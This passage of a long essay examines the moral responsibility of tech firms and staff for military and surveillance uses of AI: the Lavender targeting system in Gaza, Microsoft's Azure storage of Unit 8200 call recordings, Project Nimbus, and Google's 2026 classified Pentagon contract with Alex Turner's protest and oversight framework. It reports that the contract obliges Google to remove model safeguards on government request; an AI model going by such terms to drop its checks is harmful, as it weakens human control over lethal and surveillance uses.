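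How close a contribution is to a harmful use is easy to misjudge, because it depends on how much adaptation remains, not on where a component ends up. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mention the Russian Lancet, an attack drone that tracks targets with a computing module from the American firm Nvidia. The module is inside the weapon, but its designers made it for general use and did nothing to adapt it for killing. A police force that wants to use a general paper on face recognition must still find engineers, gather local photographs, train a model and connect it to its records. The Uyghur paper included part of that work, and according to the plaintiffs, Cisco did nearly all of it.

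The hardest case is an author who foresees the wrong but is only distantly involved, such as someone who improves general face recognition today knowing that Chinese police will benefit. Her contribution is small, and the good uses may justify it. Some of her decisions can still affect how useful the work is to the police, such as whether to label faces by ethnicity, whom to work with and whether to release the data. It is important to make these decisions before publication. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew a dataset of about ten million face photographs after reports that Chinese surveillance companies had used it, but ID Tech Wire found that such datasets still circulate among academics after being withdrawn.

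Joseph Redmon, an American computer scientist, created YOLO, a fast and widely used program for finding objects in images. In 2020 he announced that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and its effects on privacy. Other programmers released a new version of YOLO within months. His decision did not slow the technology, and his earlier work remained available, but he did not work on the later versions.

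## Cloud computing and target selection in Gaza

Falun Gong members accused Cisco's engineers of writing software to identify believers. The American companies whose technology Israel used in the Gaza war face a different accusation. According to published accounts, the Israeli military built its own software for finding targets, and the companies supplied storage, computing power and general AI services such as translation. Microsoft, whose role is best documented, responded that it cannot see everything its customers do. How much blame it bears depends largely on whether it should have checked how the Israeli military was using its services.

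The war began on 7 October 2023, when the Palestinian armed group Hamas led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Israeli military officials have since put the number of people killed in Gaza at about 70,000.

### How Lavender rated people

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call, published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers of a system named Lavender. *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) summarises these accounts. According to the officers, the developers trained the software on photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social media links to identify what known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, had in common. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they matched. People with high scores went on a list of possible targets, which at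 one point held 37,000 names.

The probable method is positive unlabelled learning, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Engineers give an algorithm data on people whom the military already suspects and on a much larger population about whom it knows little. The algorithm finds features that are common among the suspects and looks for other people who share them. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who became head of Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, that year, suggests features such as belonging to a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Many civilians also change phones and addresses repeatedly in a war. Officers set the score above which a person counted as a target. A lower threshold would produce a longer list with more mistakes.

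The officers said the military knew that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on its list, Lavender marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. Careful review might have caught many of these errors, but one officer, in an excerpt published by Longreads (2024), said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target and that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". At that speed, one person could have reviewed the whole list in about five working weeks. Reviewers mainly checked that the target was male, which could not show whether the software had mistaken a civilian man for a militant.

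The officers also said that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and tended to bomb the men at home. Another tool, Where's Daddy?, tracked phones to show when a target had arrived home. A strike on someone listed by mistake could therefore kill his whole family.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) reject this account. Their explanation, last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. The IDF say that an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians. They say nobody may treat a person as a target merely because he is in the database.

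Much of this describes the rules, whereas the officers were describing practice early in the war, so both accounts could be partly accurate. The description of Lavender as a mere database is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch found a presentation from February 2023 in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. The group believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. But nobody outside the military can yet link a particular death to a score. The six officers are anonymous, and Human Rights Watch could not document when the military used the tools or how much other intelligence it considered.

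The presentation is also good evidence that the army developed the system itself. A cloud company's role would be less direct, storing and processing the intelligence that such tools use.

### What Microsoft supplied

An Associated Press investigation, carried by Fortune (2025), found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose sharply after the Hamas attack. The military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. In March 2024 its use of AI services was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the attack, according to a summary by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Its use of Microsoft's servers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war. The military's use of AI services may have been very low before the attack, which would make the 200-fold rise less striking. But the reporters found these figures in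 internal company information, so Microsoft had them too.

Microsoft (2025) confirmed in May that it sold Israel's defence ministry software, professional services, cloud storage and AI services, including translation. After interviewing dozens of employees and investigating with help from an outside firm, the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

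Three months later, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian, reported that Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls onto Microsoft's own servers, on its Azure cloud platform. Sariel had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. By early 2022 Microsoft engineers were in daily contact with the unit as they worked together on a separate, customised area of the platform. The unit had been able to store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, and could now store those of millions of people. Leaked documents suggested that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, were in the Netherlands by July 2025, but did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

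Three Israeli intelligence sources said that the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several sources said that the archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it searched the archive for an excuse.

The investigation is less conclusive about what Microsoft knew. The leaked documents do not appear to state the project's purpose. One intelligence source said that executives of the Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed it, because the unit had told them that it was out of server space and that the files were audio. Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military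 denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, but Microsoft's own review soon undermined that denial.

### The review and the cut-off

Microsoft announced on 15 August 2025 that the law firm Covington & Burling would investigate. On 25 September its president told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. The investigators worked only from Microsoft's financial records, internal documents and messages, and did not open the ministry's files.

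The cut-off was narrow, and Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with software, cloud services, AI translation and cybersecurity. Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to any of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and an Israeli official said the decision would do "no damage" to operations, SecurityWeek reported. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

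Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026 after an internal investigation. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, as summarised by The Decoder, Microsoft had examined whether the subsidiary was open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers responsible for governance reportedly left too, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli business.

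Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, omitted these departures and reported that Covington's findings had not changed. The company promised stricter reviews before national security contracts, regular policy reviews, more staff training and a channel for anonymous reports. It also promised to look at how employees in some countries handle security clearances. This last promise may matter most, because an employee with an Israeli clearance may know what a customer is doing and be forbidden to tell managers abroad, so headquarters may not find out.

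Microsoft fired an engineer who interrupted Nadella's speech at a conference in May 2025, shouting that the company was helping to kill Palestinians. In August it fired four workers over protests on its campus, including a sit-in in Smith's office. Most employers would object to a sit-in, but the protesters had described the ministry's use of Azure more accurately than the company's statement in May had. Microsoft disabled the services about four weeks after the last dismissals.

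### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon have less freedom to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 they signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies. Breese (2026) writes in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government entities. According to documents leaked in October 2025, if a foreign court ordered a company to hand over Israeli data and barred it from telling Israel, the company would send Israel a payment whose amount matched the telephone code of the court's country. Both companies denied evading any legal obligation.

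Google has said that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Training materials leaked in 2022 showed that government departments, including the defence ministry, could use Google's tools to detect faces, track objects and analyse sentiment. Both can be true, because the purpose of a contract does not limit what a customer does under it.

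There is less evidence about the military's use of Nimbus than about its use of Azure. Breese cites a 2024 New York Times report to show that the defence ministry used these tools to identify Palestinians. The report was about Google Photos, a consumer service open to anyone, so it is weak evidence about Nimbus.

In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins against the contract in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 50 in all, according to the campaign No Tech for Apartheid. Google said everyone it fired had taken part in the disruption, which the campaign disputed. After resigning from Google DeepMind, Sofia Liguori defied a lifetime ban on former employees disparaging the company. Google then told its British staff in November 2026 that it would no longer enforce the ban.

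### The accusation and the answers

Francesca Albanese, the United Nations special rapporteur on human rights in the Palestinian territories, made the broadest case against the companies in a June 2025 report, *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*. She wrote that repression of Palestinians had become increasingly automated, with technology companies providing dual-use infrastructure for mass surveillance. She also argued that keeping servers in Israel shielded the state from accountability. Radeljić lists Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Palantir among the firms she named. She urged companies to end their involvement and asked courts to investigate their executives.

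The strongest version of the accusation does not require that any company knew about a particular strike. The companies knew that their customer was a government whose army ruled an occupied population. In 2014, 43 veterans of Unit 8200 had publicly refused to serve in the occupied territories, saying that the unit collected private information on Palestinians who posed no threat. From October 2023, the companies could read about the number of dead every day. Microsoft sold the military more services as the war went on, and had forecast in internal documents that Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Radeljić adds the principle from political theory that private bodies should take more responsibility the more they shape political outcomes.

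Israel denies committing genocide and dismissed Albanese's report as legally groundless. The United States imposed sanctions on her in July 2025, partly because of letters she had written to companies. Microsoft said in May 2025 that, as far as it knew, it had kept to its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza.

The charge of complicity in genocide depends on proof that Israel committed genocide, which legally requires intent to destroy a group. Radeljić suggests that genocide can also emerge from engineered systems without anyone intending it. That would make accomplices harder to identify, because there would be no principal offender for them to help. His view also distracts from the decisions people made. How the military uses such systems is a matter of "human decisions", as Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch says in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s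 AI-powered warfare*. Officers chose the threshold, the permitted number of civilian deaths and the time spent on review. Radeljić concedes that military secrecy makes it difficult to establish direct causal responsibility for the harm.

Microsoft's responsibility for the surveillance does not depend on the genocide question. An army may intercept its enemy's calls, but recording a whole population is much harder to justify, and Human Rights Watch argues that Israel's collection of data from Gaza appears to violate the right to privacy. If +972 Magazine is right that Azure let the unit expand its surveillance from tens of thousands of suspects to millions of people, Microsoft's contribution to this wrong was large and direct, because the archive could not exist without storage. Its contribution to deaths in air strikes was less direct, because analysts and commanders still had to turn a recording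 into a target.

The sources disagree about how essential Microsoft was. Some told +972 Magazine that the military could not have held so much data on its own servers, while another said buying the necessary equipment would have been much cheaper than using Microsoft's.

### When not looking is a fault

Microsoft's defence relies on a sound principle that a cloud company has no general duty to read what its customers store. If it read their files to check for wrongdoing, it would expose hospitals, lawyers and dissidents as well as armies.

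But Microsoft's own review shows that it could investigate without reading customers' data. Within six weeks it had found enough in its business records to cut off a client. Most of those records must already have existed in May, when Microsoft announced that it had found nothing. The earlier inquiry was mainly about harm to people in Gaza, so perhaps nobody thought to look for stored phone calls until the Guardian made a specific allegation. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" under its privacy commitments. Microsoft could not access the recordings, but it could see the size of the archive, the customer's name and its own engineers' messages.

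The IG Farben judges held that the size of Zyklon B deliveries alone proved little, and Microsoft could likewise say that storing a great deal of data is consistent with ordinary military business. But Unit 8200's job is to intercept communications, so there were few innocent explanations for its request to store huge quantities of audio. The public evidence would probably not satisfy the knowledge standard for anyone at headquarters, but Microsoft seems to fail Lepora and Goodin's moral test because it could and should have found out.

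A supplier should investigate more carefully when the possible wrong is more serious, the warnings are more specific and checking is easier. By these criteria, Microsoft's ignorance became less excusable over time. In 2021 it had a prestigious customer and a stated interest in security, though the veterans' letter was already public. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that foreign human rights laws might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. There is no sign that Microsoft saw that warning, but its lawyers could have read the same laws. By early 2025 it had the Associated Press's findings and complaints from its own staff, and it could have questioned the engineers who had worked with the unit.

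Microsoft had also shown that it could examine requests when it chose to. In the weeks after the Hamas attack, it gave the Israeli government emergency help in rescuing hostages. It says that it approved some requests and refused others while protecting the privacy of civilians in Gaza. To make those decisions, its staff must have known what each request was for.

Google and Amazon are at fault for a different reason. When they agreed not to withdraw service, they gave up most of their power to act on anything they discovered, and so most of their reason to investigate. A government can reasonably insist that a foreign company not cut off service to its hospitals or tax office in a crisis, but the contract could have guaranteed those services while leaving the companies free to refuse to serve an intelligence unit.

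Defenders of the companies can point out that the cut-off seems to have achieved little, since the data could go elsewhere. But Unit 8200 could plan to move it to Amazon partly because Amazon had signed such a contract. If the other suppliers had kept the freedom to refuse, as Microsoft had, the unit might have had to buy its own servers or store less. In *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business credits Microsoft with taking firm steps once it had evidence. That credit is fair, and neither Google nor Amazon is known to have done anything similar.

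In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations asked Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business linked to serious abuses. Microsoft published only a summary of the findings. According to Globes, the defence ministry wants to renew its contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for simple applications such as desktop software. Word processing adds little to a surveillance programme, so Microsoft could defend renewing that part. Before it sells storage or translation to an intelligence unit again, it should find out whose conversations the unit plans to process.

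## Google and the Pentagon, from Project Maven to the classified contract of 2026

Google employees have twice organised against a contract with the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense. The company yielded in 2018 but not in 2026. The protesters had no vote on either contract, so each had to decide whether to stay and press the company to change course, refuse the work they objected to, or resign, as Joseph Rotblat did at Los Alamos.

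### Project Maven and the promises of 2018

Military drones film far more than analysts can watch, so in 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyze some of the footage with software. Engineers train the software on video frames in which people have marked vehicles, buildings and other objects, until it can find and label similar objects in new footage. According to CNAS's *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), Maven was the American military's first operational system to use deep learning, a method that passes data through many layers of processing.

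Google's contract was worth a few million dollars. The company said its software only flagged images for people to review. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, describes the video analysis as part of the military's targeting work, so the software could help someone choose where to fire even though it fired nothing itself.

In spring 2018 about 4,000 of Google's 85,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the Project Maven contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Several people resigned, including the engineer Laura Nolan. On 1 June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

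A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". They also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose violated international law or human rights. Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

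The list was less strict than the letter. The main purpose of labelling drone video is not to injure anyone, so a manager who wanted to keep Maven might have argued that the list allowed it.

That July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a stricter pledge. People and organisations who sign it promise not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, and not to support anyone who does. The institute argued, among other things, that machines should not take lives when nobody would be to blame for the decision. More than 5,000 people have signed, including Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. DeepMind also signed as an organisation.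 Only the signers can release themselves from a personal pledge, even if their company changes its principles, and they owe an explanation if they do.

### How the exclusions disappeared

DeepMind's founders were wary of military work from the start. When Google bought the London company in 2014, the founders obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for weapons. But DeepMind's research went into products that Google's cloud business sold to governments. Google signed Project Nimbus with Israel in 2021, and won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter in 2024 calling on Google to drop its contracts with military organisations.

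On 4 February 2025 Google removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its principles. The post announcing the change, which Hassabis co-wrote, cited global competition for leadership in AI. The remaining principles still referred to human oversight, international law and human rights. That December the Pentagon launched an internal chatbot service based on Google's Gemini models, and by March 2026 Google was supplying Gemini agents for the Pentagon's three million personnel on unclassified networks. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* describes this sequence and says each step was defensible on its own.

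In April Google extended Gemini to the classified networks that the military uses for mission planning, intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. The agreement permits use for "any lawful government purpose". On 27 April, as news of the likely deal spread, almost 600 employees sent Pichai a letter urging him to refuse, and Google confirmed the agreement the next day. About a thousand people eventually signed. More than 20 of the first signers were directors or vice presidents, and a third of the signers asked to stay anonymous because they feared retaliation.

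### The clause on surveillance and weapons

Google's defenders can point to a clause in which both sides agree that its system is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons, which the clause takes to include choosing targets, and that it "should not" serve either purpose without "appropriate human oversight and control". These were the two uses that worried staff most. The Information, a technology news site, made the wording public.

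Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the clause has no legal weight. In The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, he explains that "should not" means such use would be unwelcome, but the government would not breach the contract by going ahead. Amos Toh of New York University's Brennan Center adds that "appropriate human oversight" need not require a person to be involved between identifying a target and ordering fire. The clause can also be read as permitting mass surveillance of Americans as long as somebody oversees it, and it gives people in other countries no protection from surveillance.

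Even a firmer clause would be hard to enforce, because the agreement gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google must also adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Bullock told Beatrice Nolan that Google has to remove any safeguard in the model that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms under its own Pentagon contract, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

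The word "lawful" excludes less than it seems to. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that American agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Lawfare, an American website on national security law, notes that the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard rules for federal contracts. If so, the only safeguards are those the parties negotiated, and nobody can judge whether they are enforceable without knowing the type of agreement.

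The employees' letter raised a more basic objection, that Google cannot see what officers ask its models on classified networks or what they do with the answers, because those networks are not connected to the public internet. The signers concluded that Google could avoid association with inhumane uses only by refusing all classified work.

That objection affects how to judge Google's responsibility, because Google will have far less to check than Microsoft, which at least had invoices and staff messages in the case of Unit 8200. A company can't be at fault for failing to discover what it has no way to discover, so its duty to find out applies mainly before it signs. Google knew enough before it signed to foresee some uses, since the Pentagon had not ruled out fully autonomous weapons and was asking Congress for $54.6 billion for a group devoted to autonomous warfare.

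Google replied in a statement to Gizmodo that it was proud to be part of a broad consortium of companies supporting national security. It listed logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure as examples of the work, and repeated that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Most of the listed work is unobjectionable, and much of it is useful. But the contract permits every lawful use, so it is not limited to these examples.

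Google still turns down some military work. On 11 February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest, in which it had reached a later stage, for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. The official reason was a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The Next Web concludes that Google is willing to sell general access to its models but not to build a particular weapon.

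Building a drone controller is morally different from supplying a general model, because an engineer who builds the controller knows what it is for and shapes how it works. But the difference is smaller if the customer can use the general model to write the controller. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that current language models are too slow and too large to run on a drone. He was more worried that the contract would set a precedent for later models without those limitations.

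### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* gives the fullest account of the attempt to stop the deal from inside Google. Turner had been a research scientist at DeepMind and published the essay on 15 July 2026, after he left. It quotes public documents but also describes private conversations, which he tells readers to give less weight because they cannot check them.

Turner's campaign was first about Google's work for the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers shot and killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, in January. He learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved, and wanted it to stop. He did not expect a petition to work, or even the resignation of a hundred engineers. He reasoned that an AI company depends on a few people who are very hard to replace, so persuading one of them might be enough. He chose Dean, who was by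 then chief scientist and joint leader of the Gemini project, and who had publicly criticised the immigration authorities. Dean suggested that he write to Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud. Turner did, and says none of them answered.

In late February the Pentagon threatened to punish Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, unless it dropped its red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Turner now wanted to stop Google from accepting the terms that Anthropic was resisting. He was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose founder, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. At the closing session, which Turner recorded, Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket". He said the association would try to poll its members on supporting Anthropic, if there was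 time. The poll never took place. Turner says an officer of the association gave him changing reasons, which he paraphrases without including the officer's messages.

Turner also pressed the issue inside Google. On 26 February, the day after the closing session, he posted a message in DeepMind's discussion channel urging the company to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues marked it with a heart. He wrote to them privately and used their support to start a petition to Dean, which about 250 employees of DeepMind and Google Research signed within a day or two. It asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines. The *New York Times* obtained the text, so the petition's wording does not depend on Turner's account. The petition covered surveillance of Americans only, although a footnote recorded that many signers opposed warrantless surveillance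 of anyone. They had narrowed the request to improve its chances, and Turner later regretted making that concession before any negotiation had started.

Anthropic sued the government in March over its designation as a "supply chain risk". Turner then helped to gather signatures for an amicus brief, in which outsiders advise a court. The signers, who worked for competing laboratories, told the court that Anthropic's concerns were legitimate. Turner says that he brought in eight of the 18 signers from DeepMind and that he also invited Dean, who signed. On 18 March the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because of the 2018 protests and partly because its researchers had signed the brief. Their reluctance is the best evidence that staff pressure, including the Maven protest eight years earlier, still had some influence in 2026.

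Turner writes that senior managers kept telling him Google would never accept such terms. He sent them a memo arguing that it would, citing the company's government contracts and its record of conceding when less was at stake.

### The framework he proposed

He also thought that Dean would need something specific to ask Pichai for. He took holiday to write a 25-page proposal, and published a general version as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It has two standards:

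- **Human control over force.** Nobody may use the company's AI in a system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over each attack. That person must be identifiable and accountable, and must form an independent judgement. A system that recommends targets too fast for anyone to assess them fails, even if a human formally approves each one.
- **No untargeted profiling.** Nobody may use the company's AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people who were not already specific subjects of investigation or known parties to an armed conflict. The rule covers data bought from brokers.

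In one respect, the first standard is much stronger than a proposal then before Congress. Axios reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a "five-second rule" to ensure meaningful human control of AI weapons. The Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets would have passed a test based on time alone, but Turner's standard depends on whether the person could actually evaluate the target.

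The proposal would also treat a company as knowing about a misuse if it failed to ask questions that the facts would have led a reasonable person to ask. The company would have to keep models with general targeting and profiling abilities on servers it could monitor and switch off. It could install a model on an isolated network only for other work, and only after removing those abilities.

A seven-member board of senior staff, chosen by the chief scientist, would review the relevant contracts but could not block them. A yearly report to all the company's AI staff would include the number of times the chief executive had overridden the board's findings. Turner deliberately kept this sanction mild so that management might agree to it.

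The framework has a large gap because it exempts ordinary cloud services such as storage and computing power. It would not have stopped Microsoft from storing Unit 8200's recordings, and it might not have affected the cloud sales to Homeland Security that first angered Turner. He evidently judged that he could not win everything at once.

Turner presented the proposal to Dean over lunch on 17 March. Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review board, and Turner's account gives no other details of the conversation. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. By Turner's account, their junior colleagues seemed keen but expected an answer to take months, and the two senior staff stopped replying. He learned from a chat group that the contract had been signed. While still an employee, he publicly called the deal shameful and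 wrote that Google "can't veto usage". He resigned without another job to go to.

Turner concludes that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. Because the contract contains no binding limit, he also concludes that Dean probably never made the threat. The evidence does not settle either point. Pichai might have let Dean go, and the Pentagon had just shown with Anthropic what it did to companies that refused. Turner grants that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework, but thinks Google could then have walked away. On 5 August he added to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Dean had since left Google, and that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon.

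### The others who left

In July, Turner knew of only one other person who had quit over the contract. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, announced in June that he was leaving and said that management had lost its moral compass. *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"* (Collins, 2026) quotes him calling the decision "unavoidable".

Two more resignations became public in October. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified uses, or for safely developing superintelligent AI in the future. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces much of the BBC's report.

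Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had worked on using AI to route electricity through power grids more efficiently. She joined in 2023 and learned about Project Nimbus during maternity leave. After returning in August 2025, she wrote to her team about it and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She told Breese that when she shared news articles containing the word "genocide" in internal channels, the company deleted her posts for aggressive language. The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, and she formally resigned on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her farewell letter, which urged colleagues to "stay human" and predicted that racing to deploy AI agents would be "a net evil".

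Breese credits Liguori with helping to bring about Google's November promise not to enforce its lifetime ban on disparagement, and the timing supports that. The promise is less secure than removing the ban from contracts, and Google announced it only to British staff.

The promise still matters to anyone thinking of resigning. A lifetime ban on criticism would have much the same effect as the silence imposed on Rotblat. Google's staff told the BBC they were afraid to speak.

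People who protest without resigning take risks too. Foxglove, a British legal campaign group, is supporting an engineer who says Google fired him for objecting to its work for Israel. Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) also describes the attempt by DeepMind's British staff to unionise. Members of the Communication Workers Union at the laboratory voted 98 per cent in favour of asking Google to recognise their union. Fortune (2026) reported that the staff wanted an ethics oversight body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

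Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to The Manila Times' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionize, offers talks* (2026). It described the request as one to bargain over pay, hours and holiday. Recognition on those subjects would not by itself give staff a right to refuse military work, which they would have to negotiate separately. Such a right would help people who want no part in a project but need to keep their jobs or visas.

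### Whether to stay at the table

Hassabis has defended both military work and staying close to the people who decide on it. When an interviewer asked in 2025 whether he had compromised on the 2014 condition, he replied that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could assume democratic values would win, and that Google therefore needed to work with governments. He added that Google's principles had not changed and had always required the benefits to "substantially outweigh" the risk of harm. Turner answers that a principle is a commitment made in advance, so that you cannot argue yourself out of it later. Turner is right about the history, at least, because the 2018 principles listed things that Google would not do, and the 2025 version replaced that list with a judgement about benefits and risks.

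Hassabis's argument for seeking influence from inside Google is stronger. He had once tried and failed to give DeepMind an independent legal structure within the company. He told a writer, for a book about the company, that a board set up to guard safety would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that limits set years in advance would probably be the wrong ones. He thought it better to earn the trust of Google's leaders and take part in the discussion when a safety question arose. Turner replies that an insider faces the same pressure as a board, while owning shares in the company, having friends among its managers, and acting where nobody outside can see. He also asks what Hassabis's influence has achieved, since the contract contains no binding ethical term.

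The withdrawal from the drone contest shows that someone inside Google can still stop a project. Hassabis may also have prevented something worse that the public will never hear about, but influence that nobody can observe isn't evidence that staying works. An executive who uses such influence to justify staying should be able to name, at least to his own staff, one decision that came out differently because he was there.

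Gregory Allen, who had led a study of AI and national security for the American intelligence agencies, made the most direct argument for taking part in military AI work. Within days of Google's decision on Maven, he wrote in *Nature* that such withdrawals create "a great moral hazard". He argued that armed forces will adopt AI as surely as they adopted electricity, and that they need talented researchers to help them stay within ethical limits. CNAS, a Washington think tank, republished the article.

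Maven's later history supports the first half of this. Palantir took over the project and has since increased its investment in it to $13 billion, and the American military has used Maven to select targets in the war with Iran. Google's refusal kept its engineers out of that work but did not stop it. Nobody can say whether the work would have been done more carefully with Google's staff on it. Allen's argument also depends on researchers having influence over how the military uses what they build. Under the 2026 contract, Google supplies its models and gives up any control over their use, so a researcher can't justify the deal by the good influence she would have.

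Many researchers would have agreed with Allen about military work in general. When CSET surveyed 160 AI professionals about Pentagon projects in 2020, 38 per cent felt positive about working on one, nearly 40 per cent were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative. The biggest attraction was cutting-edge research on complex problems, much like the curiosity that Rotblat noticed at Los Alamos. The survey is small and old, and it came before the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" terms. Petitions are a poor substitute for surveys because they count only people willing to sign. About 5 per cent of Google's employees signed the Maven letter. Well under 1 per cent signed the 2026 letter, but the company had not told its staff about the new contract, and many had never heard of the letter.

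Laura Nolan, who resigned in 2018, gave other reasons for the weaker protest. She said that layoffs have made engineers easier to frighten, that managers hope AI will replace some of them, and that after Maven Google shut down many of the internal mailing lists staff had used to organise. Competition also made protest harder. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

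An employee who objects to the deal therefore has less chance of changing it than her predecessors had. Before Google signed, staying to press for changes was clearly reasonable, since the Pentagon was hesitating and the terms were still open. Now that Google has signed, whether staying is reasonable depends on what she works on. Somebody who improves Gemini contributes directly, if only a little, to what the military receives, and she can no longer claim not to know that the military is a customer. Liguori's work on power grids contributed almost nothing to what the military receives. She complained that such projects made the company look good, and called them "the nice face of the devil". That is a fair reason to leave, but it would be harsh to blame a colleague who stayed to cut carbon emissions.

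Leaving may not slow the work. A current DeepMind employee told the BBC that people at the start of their careers could fill the vacancies, in "a changing of the guard". The replaceability argument is strongest for junior staff and weak for the few people Turner was trying to reach, whose departure would be a serious loss to Google. They can also put more pressure on the company, so they have less excuse for staying quiet.

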